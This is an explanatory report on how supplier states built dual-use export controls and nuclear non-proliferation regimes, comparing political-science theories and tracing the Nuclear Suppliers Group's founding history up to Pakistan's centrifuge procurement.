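# How technology-leading states shape international safety and non-proliferation rules for dual-use technology

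## What is dual-use technology, and who makes the rules for it?

Dual-use technology means goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Governments restrict trade in it because a product used in a power station, bank or laboratory may also help its buyer make weapons. Supplier states, those whose firms or agencies export the technology, have written most of these restrictions, alone or in small groups. No world authority writes them, but many other states have adopted the same rules.

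Legal definitions of dual-use technology vary a little. European Union law covers any item, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. The American definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, also mentions terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The EAR, or Export Administration Regulations, are the main US rules on dual-use exports, but they also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones.

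Uranium enrichment is the classic example of dual-use technology because it can produce both reactor fuel and material for warheads. It raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, above the 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235, as the nuclear policy analyst James Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, while a practical warhead needs at least 80 percent.

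Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects military orders as well as bank transfers and medical records. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, as training and running AI models requires. The same chips can help a drug company search for molecules or an army pick out targets in satellite images.

The term "dual-use" also has a narrower sense, which Acton calls subtly but confusingly different. In the broader sense, plutonium is dual-use because it can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Export officials often reserve the term for non-nuclear components with both nuclear and non-nuclear applications. One example is the pressure transducer, a sensor that can monitor an enrichment plant and does similar work in other industries. Nuclear exporters therefore keep separate lists for equipment designed for nuclear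 use and for general industrial goods such as machine tools and lasers.

### Non-proliferation rules and safety rules

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or the means to make it, to more states or groups. Non-proliferation rules limit who gets a technology, while safety rules govern how those who already have it should use it to prevent accidents. Nuclear specialists also speak of security, by which Acton means keeping unauthorised people away from civilian nuclear material and facilities.

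A plant can satisfy safety rules and still raise serious questions under non-proliferation rules. In September 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, a method that might make a secret facility smaller and harder to detect. The commission held that its only non-proliferation role was to check how the applicant, GE Hitachi, protected classified information. It left all other proliferation questions to the rest of the executive branch, which, on Acton's account, ignored the issue. Of the organisations that knew the process in detail, only GE Hitachi had assessed the proliferation risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

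The two kinds of rule also place different obligations on states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other parties to give up nuclear weapons. The Convention on Nuclear Safety makes no such distinction. It is legally binding and had 98 parties in April 2026, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). The UK made a typical safety complaint at that meeting, in that it concerned how a plant was regulated rather than whether Ukraine should have reactors. It said Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant was preventing Ukraine's regulator from doing its job.

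States agree on safety more easily, at least in principle, because a state loses nothing when its neighbour's reactor runs well. Non-proliferation rules require some states to go without something that others keep, and even the meaning of "non-proliferation" is disputed. Acton notes that many analysts and officials, particularly from the Global South, want the term to include limits on the growth of existing arsenals. Exporters usually use his own narrower definition, which covers only the spread of weapons to new states.

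Trade often serves both safety and non-proliferation. A country that legally buys a reactor gets large advantages in safety and reliability over one that tries to build its own, so it has a reason to accept the seller's non-proliferation conditions.

### Three sources of influence

A state can lead in a technology by doing the best research, selling the most abroad, or having the most influence when engineers write technical standards. Different states can lead in each of these ways, but people often call a country a leader without saying which they mean.

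Research strength is the capacity to invent and improve a technology, and scholars usually measure it by spending, publications and patents. The United States had this strength in nuclear power. The American government first sponsored the light water reactor to drive submarines, and the reactor is now the basis of Chinese, French, Japanese and South Korean designs.

Export share is the portion of foreign demand that a state's firms supply. By Acton's count, vendors from seven countries sold power reactors internationally around 2016: Canada, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Four of the seven were selling or building on designs derived from American ones, so the United States had gained competitors in technology it had invented. A country with strong research can also be a customer. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, supplies centrifuges to enrichment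 plants in the United States and France as a "black box" so that the operator never learns the classified design.

Supply is much more concentrated at some stages of production than at others. Acton reports that about 110 states had some ability to make non-nuclear components for nuclear facilities, but only fourteen operated enrichment plants. An exporter of centrifuges therefore has far fewer rivals than an exporter of valves.

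A state's influence in standards bodies is harder to measure. In these committees, experts from companies and governments agree on technical specifications, and a state has influence if its experts draft texts that others adopt. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, reserve the word "leadership" for this kind of influence, in which a state sets rules and standards and other states accept them. They distinguish leadership from being technologically ahead, and they argue that buying or copying a product does not make the buyer a follower. Toyota studied American production methods closely without intending to follow the United States. The Chinese firm Huawei sold cost-effective telecommunications equipment in many countries, yet the United States banned it and many governments did the same.

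Fang and Zhang distinguish leadership, which followers choose to align with, from authority that compels. The distinction is useful, but it fits some cases better than others. Export controls often fall between the two. For example, a country that needs reactor fuel may accept inspections because no seller will deliver without them.

### Licences, lists, safeguards and standards

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go abroad. In the EU, an exporter who applies for a licence must tell the authorities who will use the item, in which country and for what. A national authority can then license exports to one or more customers for up to two years. The EU also issues general authorisations, which let exporters send some items to friendly countries, including Japan and the United States, without applying separately for each customer.

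A control list uses technical parameters to define which items need an export licence. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) pays special attention to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting them, whatever the stated purpose. Because a small change in a number can bring a product under control or release it, much of the politics of export control takes place in technical discussions among engineers. In 2025, for instance, nuclear exporters revised their list's entry for turboexpanders, which are machines that cool gas by letting it expand. They changed the outlet temperatures the entry covers and added helium to it.

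Lists always have gaps, and a determined buyer will look for them. Many states therefore add a "catch-all" rule that requires a licence for any unlisted item the authorities suspect will go into a weapon.

Safeguards apply after delivery. Through inspections and accounting, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States accept safeguards by signing agreements with the agency, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. At an enrichment plant, safeguards rely mainly on bookkeeping. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the uranium-235 in the product and the waste, so a shortfall may mean that someone has diverted material. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, though some experts think a beginner could build one with less.

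Inspectors can offer only statistical confidence because they rely on sampling and their measurements contain errors. They also cannot physically stop a government that decides to break the rules. Safeguards instead deter violations by making early discovery likely.

A technical standard is a published specification or procedure. It may describe how an encryption method turns readable text into code, or how a laboratory should test a component. Companies mostly adopt standards by choice, so that their products work with those of other companies. A standard becomes an obligation when a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

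### How a national rule becomes an international norm

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. Export rules can become norms indirectly. A government that restricts its own exporters risks their losing business to foreign competitors, so it has a strong reason to persuade other supplier states to adopt the same restriction. If they agree, each writes the common rule into its own law. They publish the rule, and states outside the group begin to use it.

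In the nuclear field, rules written by an informal group of exporters gained support beyond the group. The NPT forbids its parties to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing nuclear material unless safeguards apply, but it does not define that equipment. The exporters' group, the Zangger Committee, wrote the definition. Its members promised one another to apply the resulting list through national law, according to the committee's own account in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). In 1990 a committee of the treaty's review conference urged all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's requirements for nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

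UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires every state to have domestic controls against the spread of nuclear weapons and related materials, according to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). A government with few specialists can save a lot of work by copying an existing control list.

It is less clear how many do so. The Australia Group (2026), which covers chemical and biological exports, reports that many non-members use its lists but gives no count. Formal commitments are rarer. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro declared that they would adhere to the group's rules, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. In *General Debate Statement*, György Molnár (2026) described the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms and dual-use goods, as "a global standard". He heads the arrangement's secretariat and was recommending the lists to other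 governments, so he had reason to describe them favourably.

Even after copying a list, each government still decides which licences to grant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, records in *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* that China is outside the MTCR but has agreed to apply its guidelines. It also notes a 2010 US Congressional Research Service report on American doubts about that commitment, after reports of Chinese missile technology sales to Pakistan, Iran and North Korea.

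### The main regimes

A regime is the set of rules, lists, institutions and habits by which states govern one subject. The table lists the six regimes that matter most here. The NPT figures come from *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Australia Group's starting date from the group's 2025 statement, and the Wassenaar figures from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*.

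| Regime | Founded | Subject | Membership | Legally binding? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Opened for signature 1968, in force 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons, peaceful nuclear energy, disarmament | 191 states have joined | Yes | UNODA |
| Zangger Committee | 1971–1974 | Nuclear material and equipment under the treaty's export clause | 39 states | No | NPT Briefing Book |
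| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear exports and related dual-use goods | 48 states | No | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods and knowledge of use in chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | No | Australia Group |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Rockets, drones and their components | 35 states | No | MTCR |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; dual-use goods, including electronics, computers and information security | 42 states | No | Wassenaar Arrangement |

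India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the NPT, and North Korea withdrew in 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

A non-binding agreement between governments creates no duty under international law, although it may carry "significant moral or political weight", according to the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*. Members sometimes ignore such agreements. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India after 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members had declared that the sale would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The group has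 no formal means of enforcement. But once a government has put the group's list into national law, a company that exports listed items without a licence commits an offence.

Membership of the informal groups depends heavily on being a supplier. Every Zangger Committee member can supply items on the committee's list, and NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that this group considers the same ability when a state applies. Existing members admit new ones by consensus. Countries that only buy therefore have little say in the rules that apply to their purchases.

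The groups also differ in which suppliers belong to them. India belongs to the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement but not to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China belongs to both nuclear exporters' groups but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so unlike Russia, it has no vote on the list that covers electronics and computers.

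## Why does leading in a technology give a state influence over other states' rules?

A supplier state can refuse to sell unless the buyer accepts its conditions. This threat is weak if another supplier will sell the same thing on easier terms. A leading state's influence therefore depends on its dealings with other suppliers as well as with buyers. Some political scientists emphasise control of the market when explaining how this works for nuclear technology, while others emphasise bargains between governments or American persuasion.

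### Why competition helps buyers

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes a market made up of suppliers, buyers and great powers. The relevant buyers are governments that want a nuclear weapon or the ability to build one at short notice. The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", try to prevent sales that would help these buyers. The most sensitive products are plants for enrichment and for reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel), because a country with reactors alone cannot make material for a bomb.

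Buyers need only a few nuclear plants, so every contract leaves one winner and several disappointed suppliers. A buyer can exploit this by inviting suppliers to outbid one another. Gheorghe illustrates the advantage with a standard formula for counting combinations. If a buyer has access to ten suppliers and plays off four of them at a time, the number of possible sets of bids is:

10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210

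With only five suppliers, the same formula gives five possible groups of bidders instead of 210. No government would hold a separate auction for every group, and Gheorghe accepts that a buyer who courts too many suppliers may run short of resources. But the arithmetic shows how quickly a buyer's options grow as new suppliers enter the market.

Suppliers can compete on price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. They can also offer a larger reactor, which produces more used fuel and therefore more plutonium. Most importantly for non-proliferation rules, they can relax their conditions. A supplier with a reputation for strict inspections may lose contracts to a more lenient one. This pressure exists even when a buyer negotiates with a single supplier, because both sides know others are available.

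India used the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union skilfully in the 1950s. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not say whether they had reached an agreement with the Soviet Union, and they later told the Americans what Moscow could offer. According to Gheorghe, India got better financing, technology and terms of use from Washington than it would have from Moscow. An American firm also helped design India's reprocessing plant. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and tested a nuclear device ten years later.

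The Soviet Union failed to impose its conditions on a reactor sale to Romania because Romania had other potential suppliers. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor if it would use Soviet fuel and return the fuel afterwards. Romania was also negotiating with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract, for five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the one the Soviet Union had offered.

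### How great powers restrain sales

A great power that wants to take away buyers' alternatives has to organise the suppliers. In Gheorghe's theory, it forms a cartel whose members all follow the same rules. With a few exceptions, they stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They also require buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material and facilities, including those it built itself. Suppliers may still compete to sell reactors, but buyers can no longer bargain over the most dangerous items.

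A state needs more than technical skill to organise a cartel of nuclear suppliers. In the early Cold War, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could all build nuclear facilities and were willing to sell them despite American and Soviet objections. Gheorghe argues that only great powers have the economic and military strength to restrain other suppliers. If great powers fail to form a cartel, they can sell the technology themselves to influence how buyers use it. This was part of the reasoning behind Atoms for Peace, the programme of nuclear assistance that President Eisenhower announced in 1953.

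Restraint should work best when there is only one great power, because that power needs no rival's agreement and can press suppliers everywhere. Two great powers can each control the suppliers in their own alliance if they are willing to cooperate. When there are several, each is tempted to leave the work to the others, and any of them may block a rule that it thinks would harm its security. The table lists Gheorghe's predictions, starting with the strongest control.

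| Number of great powers | Rivalry between them | Control of sales | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Very strong | Levels off |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slows down |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Rises moderately |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Grows steeply |
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Rises sharply |

The ranking does not depend on numbers alone. Several great powers on reasonably good terms should restrain sales better than two bitter rivals.

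### What ten nuclear states can show

To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. The study divides the nuclear age into three periods: intense rivalry between two superpowers (1945–74), milder rivalry (1975–90), and American dominance (1991–2014).

Seven states acquired nuclear weapons in the first period and two in the second. In the third, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up, so the total did not change. The rate fell from roughly one new nuclear state every four years to one every eight years, and then to one in 24 years, which is the order the theory predicts.

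However, this result rests on only ten cases and is sensitive to how they are counted. Gheorghe counts India from its 1974 test, but some scholars do not, because India called the test a peaceful explosion. If India were counted from the late 1980s instead, there would be six new nuclear states in the first period and three in the second, a rate of about one every five years in both. The first seven also include the United States and Britain, which are not on Gheorghe's list of countries whose programmes benefited from the nuclear market.

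The timing also fits other explanations. In a review of the article, Early (2020) suggests that the steady growth of treaties and norms against nuclear weapons could explain the decline more simply. Suppliers also did not fully understand in the 1950s which exports were dangerous, and they may have learned this from India's nuclear test. If so, they may never again sell enrichment and reprocessing plants as freely, however many great powers there are.

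Changes in demand for nuclear weapons could matter too. Gheorghe assumes that governments seek them mainly for security and does not study why some lose interest. Romania stopped trying to keep the option of a bomb open after its 1989 revolution brought down the leader who had wanted it. By then Romania also had trouble finding suppliers. The case fits the theory, but a new government might have dropped the project anyway.

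The exceptions are also hard to interpret. North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe takes this as a sign of the group's strength, since neither country could buy from a member. But the two cases also show that a single supplier outside the group can be enough. A state that builds its own centrifuges, a route the physicist R. Scott Kemp has studied, may need even less help.

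Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, keeps the three periods and describes the market as competitive, then regulated, then tightly controlled. It examines why only ten states acquired nuclear weapons when more than thirty sought them. According to the book, China, India and Israel took advantage of competition between suppliers in the early Cold War, while Brazil and Iraq came later and faced more united suppliers.

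### Why rivals cooperated

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits awkwardly into Gheorghe's periods, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it in the 1960s, when their rivalry was supposedly too intense for effective cooperation. Gheorghe answers that the rivalry began to ease late in that decade and had eased enough by 1975 for them to create a suppliers' group. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the boundary between the periods less sharp than it appears from the counts.

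*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) starts from this cooperation and uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to combine two common views of the treaty. One is that the treaty is a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for benefits, and the other is that it is a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

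In this model, voluntary compliance and coercion each explain part of what happened, and neither would have worked alone. Most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, so they comply voluntarily. A few want nuclear weapons regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. If those few succeeded, their neighbours might reconsider complying. Coercion is demanding, so the superpowers can sustain it only if few states hold out.

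The superpowers also had to act together. Each wanted the other to share the burden, and neither wanted to restrain its own friends while its rival took advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that experience with newly nuclear allies made both sides more willing to accept that burden. France had become a difficult partner for the United States, and China for the Soviet Union. Their evidence includes records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply. Their model implies that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

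In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti counters that troublesome allies mattered less as a motive than the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which gave both sides a reason to stabilise Europe. Above all, Moscow wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Indian criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow in 1967–68, partly because it might encourage West Germany to resist. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had signed, Moscow refrained from criticising it.

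American policy was also inconsistent. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". These cases limit the model without disproving it. Superpowers may agree on non-proliferation in general and still make exceptions for countries they need.

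### Treaty terms, side payments and punishment

Coe and Vaynman explain why the superpowers worked together. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) assumes that cooperation and asks what the superpowers should offer each country. He models the nuclear powers and their fellow suppliers as a single player, and every other country as one of a pair of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina.

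Two rival countries can each build nuclear weapons at a cost of *c*. The intensity of their rivalry is *z*, which is larger than *c*. If only one country arms, it gains *z* − *c* and the other loses *z*. If both arm, each loses *c*, and if neither does, each gets zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country is better off arming whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither armed.

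The leading states can change the calculation by offering a reward, *a*, for joining the treaty and threatening a penalty, *d*, for staying out. A country has reason to join if:

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose the rivalry is worth 10 and a weapons programme costs 4, so a state that armed alone would gain 6. If the penalty for staying out is 2, the reward for joining must be at least 4.

A country might also join, collect the reward and cheat. In this example, the model requires a penalty of at least 8 if inspectors catch half of all cheaters, but 4 is enough if they catch three quarters. Better inspections therefore allow the leading states to threaten smaller penalties.

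A state that leads in a technology can offer access to states that accept its rules and deny it to those that don't. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and states outside the treaty risk losing it. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977. They used it to demand full-scope safeguards even from buyers outside the treaty, which removed one advantage of staying out.

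The leading states must also decide whether to offer everyone the same terms. One treaty is cheap to negotiate, but its reward has to be large enough for the most reluctant member, so everyone else gets more than they needed. A separate deal can give each country exactly what it requires, but each deal takes time and effort. Verdier shows that the cheapest solution is a mixture:

- **Countries that give up little by joining** get the treaty alone. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were among the quick signers.
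- **Countries that give up more** get the treaty and a side deal. The United States stopped South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant by threatening to cut off reactor fuel and equipment, while promising to keep American troops there.
- **Countries whose price is too high** stay outside and face penalties. Verdier puts India, Israel and Pakistan in this group.

Verdier tested the model on 157 countries, using the date each became free to ratify the treaty and the date it ratified, if it did. At any given time, a country with a long-running military rivalry was 41 percent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the likelihood by 71 percent. However, Latin American countries with an American guarantee under the Rio Pact, a regional defence treaty, were slower to join, and Verdier has no ready explanation for this.

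These results support the general pattern better than the idea of an exchange. Many of the guarantees came from NATO, which was founded almost twenty years before the treaty opened for signature, so the United States did not offer them in return for ratification. Ratification also did not ensure compliance, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined the treaty and later pursued weapons.

Verdier and Gheorghe disagree about the late Cold War. Gheorghe describes strong control of sales from 1975 to 1990. Verdier says the suppliers' cartel broke up in 1977, when France, West Germany and others were still willing to build sensitive plants, and recovered only in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years, and its list went out of date. In Verdier's data, the ratification rate from 1977 to 1991 was half that of other years.

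They disagree partly because they measured different things. Gheorghe counts sales of complete plants, which did fall, and leaves out trade in components. A group that never met could still discourage its members from selling a whole reprocessing plant but fail to notice a buyer collecting parts. Iraq's secret programme employed seven thousand people and escaped Western inspectors for almost a decade. The label "strong" therefore seems too generous for this period, at least for components.

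### American persuasion

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives the United States a larger role than the other theories give either superpower. The "hegemon" of the title is a state whose unrivalled material power lets it create order among other states. According to NTI's summary of the book, most states support the non-proliferation regime because American officials spent decades persuading them to.

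Gibbons classes countries' ties to the American-led order as high, moderate, weak or openly hostile, and distinguishes four kinds of pressure: low-cost diplomacy, high-cost diplomacy, rewards and coercion. Close partners should need little pressure, since they already benefit from the order and have more to lose by resisting, while more distant countries should need more. According to Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 15-35*, the evidence comes from case studies of Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba, which focus on when and how each joined the treaty.

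One of the main examples in Gibbons's book is the 1995 decision to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia wanted the United States to accept a ban on nuclear tests in return. American diplomats persuaded South Africa not to support that demand, which divided the countries that might have held out together. The extension went ahead without any legally binding promise from the nuclear powers. Gibbons concludes that American effort explains the result better than the treaty's fairness or the security needs of the countries that gave way.

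The reviewers mostly accept that the United States was central but question how much it did alone. According to a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the book sometimes underestimates other important actors. Michal Onderco makes a similar point in the roundtable, where Nicholas Miller adds that Gibbons plays down American coercion, especially in 1995. Campbell Craig, who introduced the discussion, asks whether other states helped despite American dominance or because of it. Five case studies cannot settle that question, because they can show how American officials won over a reluctant government but not how many others would have joined without being asked.

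Verdier describes countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly, which suggests that a considerable number needed little persuasion. Coe and Vaynman's model requires that number to be large. Persuasion probably mattered most for countries in the middle, which had some interest in a bomb but also wanted something from the United States. South Korea is the clearest example, but its case cannot show which theory is right, because the United States put pressure on suppliers while also making threats and promises to South Korea itself. Gheorghe attributes South Korea's decision to stop pursuing a bomb to the first, and Verdier to the second.

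### When leadership is contested

Gheorghe expects the spread of nuclear weapons to speed up as China and Russia challenge American dominance. The main example is Saudi Arabia, which bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and then sought power reactors and enrichment technology from several countries. The United States has asked some buyers to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Russia has offered to build, own and operate plants itself, so that the buyer never controls the fuel. Gheorghe argues that if China offers easier terms, the United States and Russia may have to relax their conditions to win the sale.

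Verdier's model supports the same conclusion. Being shut out of one supplier's market matters less when another supplier is available, so the penalty for staying outside the rules shrinks. In the earlier example, if the penalty falls from 2 to zero, the reward has to rise from 4 to 6. The leading states must then offer the larger reward or accept that some countries will leave.

Coe and Vaynman's model depends more on whether the great powers still want the same thing than on how many there are. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against proliferation although they were enemies. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, asks whether China would do the same, and whether the United States could afford to enforce the rules alone. The Quincy Institute (2026) argues that all three powers still have good reason to cooperate, but that a three-way arms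 race is giving other countries more reason to seek their own weapons.

Gibbons holds that the regime needs a dominant state, though not necessarily the United States. If the coming period has no dominant state, as Craig points out, the regime will lack what Gibbons says it needs. Gibbons also expects the nuclear powers' failure to disarm to cause more resentment as American power declines, since Washington will have fewer ways to win over the countries that complain.

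The predicted increase has not appeared so far. Gheorghe counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2014, when American dominance began to fade, and Tom Sauer counted nine in the 2024 roundtable. A decade is too short a time to reject the theory. In 2020, Early thought it would take another ten to twenty years to see whether sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants rise again.

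## How did nuclear exporters agree on common conditions of sale?

Nuclear exporters needed about thirty years to agree on common conditions of sale. They held private talks in the 1960s, drew up a first list of controlled items in the early 1970s, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The group then went more than thirteen years without a full meeting and settled its main dispute only in 1992.

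### Early talks and the Zangger list

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS. It came without safeguards, partly because the deal predated the IAEA, as Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime*, a study based mainly on British government archives. When India also began looking for a power reactor, the United States called a meeting of Western exporters. The members of this Western Suppliers Group reached a shared understanding of the risks but did not coordinate their controls. France in particular insisted on deciding sales case by case.

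The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave exporters a legal reason to try again. The Zangger Committee, named after the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, drew up a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers the treaty's requirement for safeguards.

American officials saw gaps in the list even before India's test. It left out know-how, such as instructions for running an enrichment plant, because the treaty's export clause does not mention technology. The committee also did not include France, which had refused to sign the treaty. Officials feared other exporters would ignore the list if France could undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) collects US records of these concerns.

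India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974 made the problem urgent. The plutonium came from the Canadian reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which allows such a reactor to run on natural uranium. A month later Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

### Why there were seven founders

In August 1974 Kissinger decided to bring the main nuclear exporters together. He did not want the United States to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that threatened many other countries first. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. He chose the small meeting, probably because a few exporters could agree more easily.

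The seven founders were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The Soviet Union exported little at the time, but it had helped sponsor the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could become a major supplier. France mattered most because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. American officials knew that France was signing new export contracts and West Germany was negotiating a loosely safeguarded sale to Brazil.

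French diplomats feared that France would be outvoted, or be made to look like a "renegade" if it refused to go along. In April 1975 Kissinger therefore assured France that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. The exporters met in London a few days later. Consensus meant any member could block a rule, and a State Department official conceded to the French that the result would be the lowest common denominator.

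### American aims and the 1975 guidelines

In late 1974 the United States sent the other governments a list of five aims. The exporters completed their guidelines in November 1975. The table compares the aims with the guidelines, using the accounts by Stewart and the National Security Archive.

| US aim in 1974 | Guidelines in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Sell to non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use | Buyer governments must promise not to use imports for nuclear explosions |
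| Put IAEA safeguards on all nuclear supplies and on the material produced with them | IAEA safeguards on trigger-list items, but not on everything else the buyer owns |
| Show special restraint in selling weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing technology | "Restraint" in such sales, and no enrichment above 20 percent in an exported plant without the supplier's consent |
| Require physical protection of materials and facilities | Required |
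| Consider strict conditions for sensitive sales to unstable regions | Suppliers consult one another about sensitive cases |

The guidelines also restricted the resale of imports to third countries, and the new trigger list covered know-how. The United States had wanted suppliers to take part in running any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but the other suppliers accepted this only as a recommendation.

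George Vest, who led the American negotiators, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements between suppliers and buyers. He warned, however, that they could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

### Why France refused full-scope safeguards

Most of the founders wanted to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. Without them, a country could import a reactor under inspection, learn from it, and build a similar one that inspectors never saw. Canada, whose reactor India had used for its test, argued hardest for this condition. British officials estimated in 1975 that four of the seven governments supported it and that two more would follow if France agreed.

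France said that making full-scope safeguards a condition of sale was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". The treaty already required its non-nuclear members to accept these safeguards, so the new rule would have extended part of the treaty to countries that had rejected it. France had rejected the treaty as discriminatory, in keeping with President de Gaulle's policy of independence from both superpowers. It also wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, where any member could veto another's sale.

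British officials sought a compromise in what they called "contamination", where any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. Inspections would then gradually spread through a buyer's nuclear industry. France proposed a narrower version, with safeguards on all material produced in an exported plant, and said it would have much the same effect in practice. The French version would still have left out a plant that the buyer built alone and ran on its own uranium.

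The British and American records give different impressions of how hard Washington pressed. Stewart describes British and American officials working together throughout the 1970s to persuade France. The National Security Archive describes the United States staying out of a 1975 argument between Canada and France because Kissinger did not want to lose French cooperation. Both accounts can be true if American officials wanted the condition but would not risk the group for it. France's reasoning is harder to check because French law has kept its nuclear records closed.

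### Thirteen years without a meeting

When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, American diplomats began to lobby openly for full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany still objected. Carter's main concern, however, was reprocessing, and he started a separate international study of nuclear fuel cycles to try to persuade other countries to give up the practice. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the safeguards question "into the long grass".

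The group held its last full meeting of the decade in September 1977. By then it had fifteen members, including several from the Soviet bloc. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but France argued that another meeting would revive suspicion among developing countries. The United States did not insist on one, having already persuaded France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan.

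Pakistan had meanwhile turned to enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had obtained centrifuge designs from the European consortium Urenco, was buying parts from Urenco's suppliers. Many of the parts were ordinary industrial goods that no trigger list covered, including inverters, which change the frequency of an electric current. Factories and lifts use inverters, but a few run at frequencies high enough to drive a centrifuge.

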